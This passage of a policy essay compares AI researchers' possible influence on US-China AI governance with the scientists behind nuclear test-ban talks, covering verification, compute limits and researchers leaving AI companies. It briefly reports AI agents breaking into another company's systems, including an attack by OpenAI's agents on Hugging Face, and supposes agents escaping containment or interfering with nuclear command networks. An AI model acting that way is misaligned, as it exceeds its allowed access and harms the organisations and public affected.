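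**Standards of validity.** This is the criterion AI researchers are furthest from meeting. The seismologists of 1959 disagreed about which stations to count, but they knew that more explosions would give them better data. Nobody can check a probability of extinction that way. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the outlook of people who already feared extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for such forecasts at all. The dispute is about what counts as evidence, so surveying more researchers would not settle it.

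Narrower claims are easier to settle. For example, investigators with the right records can establish whether an AI agent broke into another company's systems. If AI researchers confined themselves to incidents and tests, they could probably agree on standards, but they would say less about the risks that worry some of them most.

**A policy project.** Agreement on slowing or regulating AI grew quickly in 2026. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to help build the means to slow development if that became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In October, about 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international regulator (Nichols 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). In a new survey reported in November,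 more than half the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop work on the most advanced systems (Sandle 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

These are three different demands, and someone who wants a brake for emergencies may well oppose using it now. But people who wanted a test ban in 1958 also differed over which tests to ban and how to police the ban. The safety specialists therefore come fairly close to meeting Haas's definition, except on standards of validity. The wider field does not meet it, though it has moved towards the specialists' policy.

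### Nothing to measure in kilotons

The test-ban scientists argued about physical quantities. Fujimoto and Benz give another example, from the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors had to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked identical from outside. They measured neutrons, whose pattern depended on the warheads inside, and any trained expert could check the reading. Nobody has a comparable instrument that shows whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to understand what happens inside these models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that the methods cannot yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

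The amount of computing used to build a model is the most likely substitute, because inspectors can count chips. But computing measures the effort that goes into a model, and the ability that a given effort produces changes over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every year. After three years, a developer could stay within a fixed limit and still build a model that would have required eight times the limit at the start. The negotiators of 1960 had a similar problem with a limit of seismic magnitude 4.75, which would have allowed much larger explosions in Nevada than in Kazakhstan. Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting computing only in military systems, where they suspect it tracks danger more closely, and they want research to test this.

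They also compare AI with biological weapons, which governments banned in 1972 without ever agreeing on a formal verification system. Private companies do much of the relevant biology, the skills have spread around the world, and the same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. AI has all these difficulties, and software is easier to hide than a laboratory.

Verification research might overcome some of them, but according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), most of the main problems had received little or no work by early that year. As partial exceptions, the paper lists $4.1 million in grants in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025. The Berkner panel had asked for more than $52 million over two years, in 1959 dollars. Ordinary computer security can usually trust somebody, such as the chip's manufacturer, whereas a treaty inspector has to assume that the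 manufacturer, the data centre and the user may all be helping their government to cheat.

In his Columbia University oral history, von Hippel said it was no accident that Velikhov and his deputy Sagdeev were both fusion physicists. Fusion was the most open part of physics because nobody expected "any short-term economic payoff", so scientists gained more by cooperating than by competing. Working in fusion had let both men travel, and they were comfortable with Americans long before they discussed weapons with them.

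Unlike fusion research, most AI research can produce discoveries worth a great deal of money within months. Safety research is only partly an exception. Bucknall and colleagues point out that training models on people's judgements of their answers, a well-known safety technique, also made the models better products. Verification research is closer to fusion because it offers little profit. Rivals can therefore share it more safely, but companies have less reason to pay for it.

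### Leaving the companies or staying

Seismic waves and fallout cross borders, so independent scientists could study a nuclear test even if no government wanted to discuss it. Outsiders can test an AI model once a company has released it, but they cannot see how the company trained it, or what its unreleased models do, unless the company lets them.

Many of the people who can see these things work for the companies that a treaty would restrain. That does not disqualify them from giving evidence, since Bethe had helped to design the hydrogen bomb, and weapons designers signed the 1995 report that made a zero-yield ban easier to defend. But those scientists worked on a government programme, and a president could order them to provide evidence, whereas AI companies answer to shareholders and compete with one another.

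Bengio's *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026) asked safety-minded researchers to resign. He had already told the Security Council that science needed "true scientific independence from the companies". He argued that safety teams were failing to slow a dangerous race, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with the aim of releasing the next model. He conceded that people inside have far more information and resources than the public, which is the best argument for staying. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that wants to hire such researchers, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

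Employees have been freer to speak than this might suggest. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September with a public warning, prominent colleagues who stayed endorsed the view that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The 1,200 signatories in July included senior executives. Sceptics can reply that a general slowdown would benefit whichever company is ahead, and Bengio acknowledged that many people suspect a marketing stunt. Haas's test would be whether these researchers keep asking for limits even if those limits would make their own employer lose its lead.

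Some have looked for a position in between. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that he was joining METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems, because competition pushed every company to spend too little on safety. He pointed to METR's August investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Such an evaluator has no model to sell, but it depends on the companies for access to their private records.

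American officials may trust what such an evaluator finds in those records, much as they accepted the classified findings of Drell's panel in 1995. The Chinese government has little reason to, so American evaluators can probably do more to advise their own government than to help it reach an agreement with China.

### Who listens in Washington and Beijing

Evangelista's argument about domestic structure implies that American researchers will get a hearing easily but face many opponents. Getting a hearing has certainly been easy. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64 per cent of American adults held that view, and that even company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. But President Trump opposed a slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage.

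The president's opposition matters less for some proposals than for others. He has already agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents, which doesn't require slowing anything down. A treaty limiting the training of new models would need his support and then the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, where the test ban failed in 1999. American researchers therefore have a better chance with measures that one official can adopt, but these are also the easiest for a later president to drop.

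If anyone can get a proposal to China's top leaders and they accept it, it should move quickly. In 2023 Evangelista asked whether scientists have privileged access to the Chinese authorities, and whether the leaders could carry out their advice against the wishes of the security establishment. He was writing about nuclear weapons and left both questions open. On AI, there is still no public evidence that a Chinese scientist has changed the leader's mind, as Velikhov did in the Soviet Union. Chinese scholars at unofficial meetings are close to their government, but they may convey its messages to foreigners more often than they bring foreign ideas back to it.

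Evangelista also noted that contacts between Chinese and American scientists are "not so 'special'", because the two societies have so many others. A Soviet physicist who could travel was valuable to his government partly because few people could. Chinese leaders can learn what Americans think about AI from companies, students and published papers. These many contacts make any one conversation less important, but they also give AI researchers the shared methods that the seismologists lacked. People whom both governments trust are still scarce, and thousands of joint papers do not automatically produce them.

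Two other differences make it harder to persuade China's leaders to accept restraint. The Soviet economy was in relative decline from the 1970s, and the cost of the arms race gave Gorbachev a reason to listen to arguments for restraint. China's economy is strong, and AI could make it stronger. US-China AI talks are also tied to trade. According to *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026), they resumed during trade negotiations, and the September summit extended the trade truce by only two months. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore interrupt them, as the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan interrupted earlier talks.

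### Technical exchange without arms control

The view in Yang's title avoids many of these problems. Countries that fear an epidemic share warnings and test results without having to agree on how many laboratories each may have. An AI agent that escapes from one company's systems can do damage anywhere, so both governments would benefit from early warning. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, likewise want Washington and Beijing to talk regularly, after a summit that produced no formal AI agreement. Even Fujimoto and Benz accept that it may be too early for arms control. In the meantime, they recommend confidence-building measures, which make each side's activities more visible without limiting them.

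The best precedent for this approach is the Group of Scientific Experts, which had a monitoring design ready when governments wanted a test ban but had not created that demand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that, similarly, researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent AI incidents and had known for years how to mitigate them, but market incentives were not enough to make companies act. More technical exchange would not have changed those incentives.

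The comparison with disease also leaves out deliberate military use. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a dialogue whose members worry that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving leaders minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked. In Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, participants suggest restricting silent software updates and agreeing not to attack nuclear command systems. The second proposal is a form of arms control. It might be sensible to keep talks on accidents technical and negotiate about weapons separately, so that a failure in one does not end the other.

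### What would settle the argument

Some events over the next few years would be much easier to explain if AI researchers had real influence:

- American and Chinese researchers write a joint technical report on verification, and both governments adopt it as a basis for negotiation. The report of 1958 met this standard but began to fall apart within months, so a successor would also have to survive its first awkward data.
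- Teams from both countries test the same model separately and publish matching results, including some that embarrass their own side. No delegation managed this in 1959.
- One government accepts something it had refused, such as foreign inspectors in a data centre, soon after its own scientists proposed it and without a new crisis or a new leader to explain the change.
- Researchers at the leading company go on supporting a limit after their managers turn against it.

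Other events would favour the sceptics. The two governments might agree on limits after a serious accident, using terms that officials had drafted and no researcher had proposed, or they might set up a joint panel of experts and then ignore it. The hardest result to interpret would be an agreement that closely follows a published proposal by well-connected scholars, since they may have known what their governments already intended. Only dated records from inside both governments could show whether the proposal influenced the agreement.
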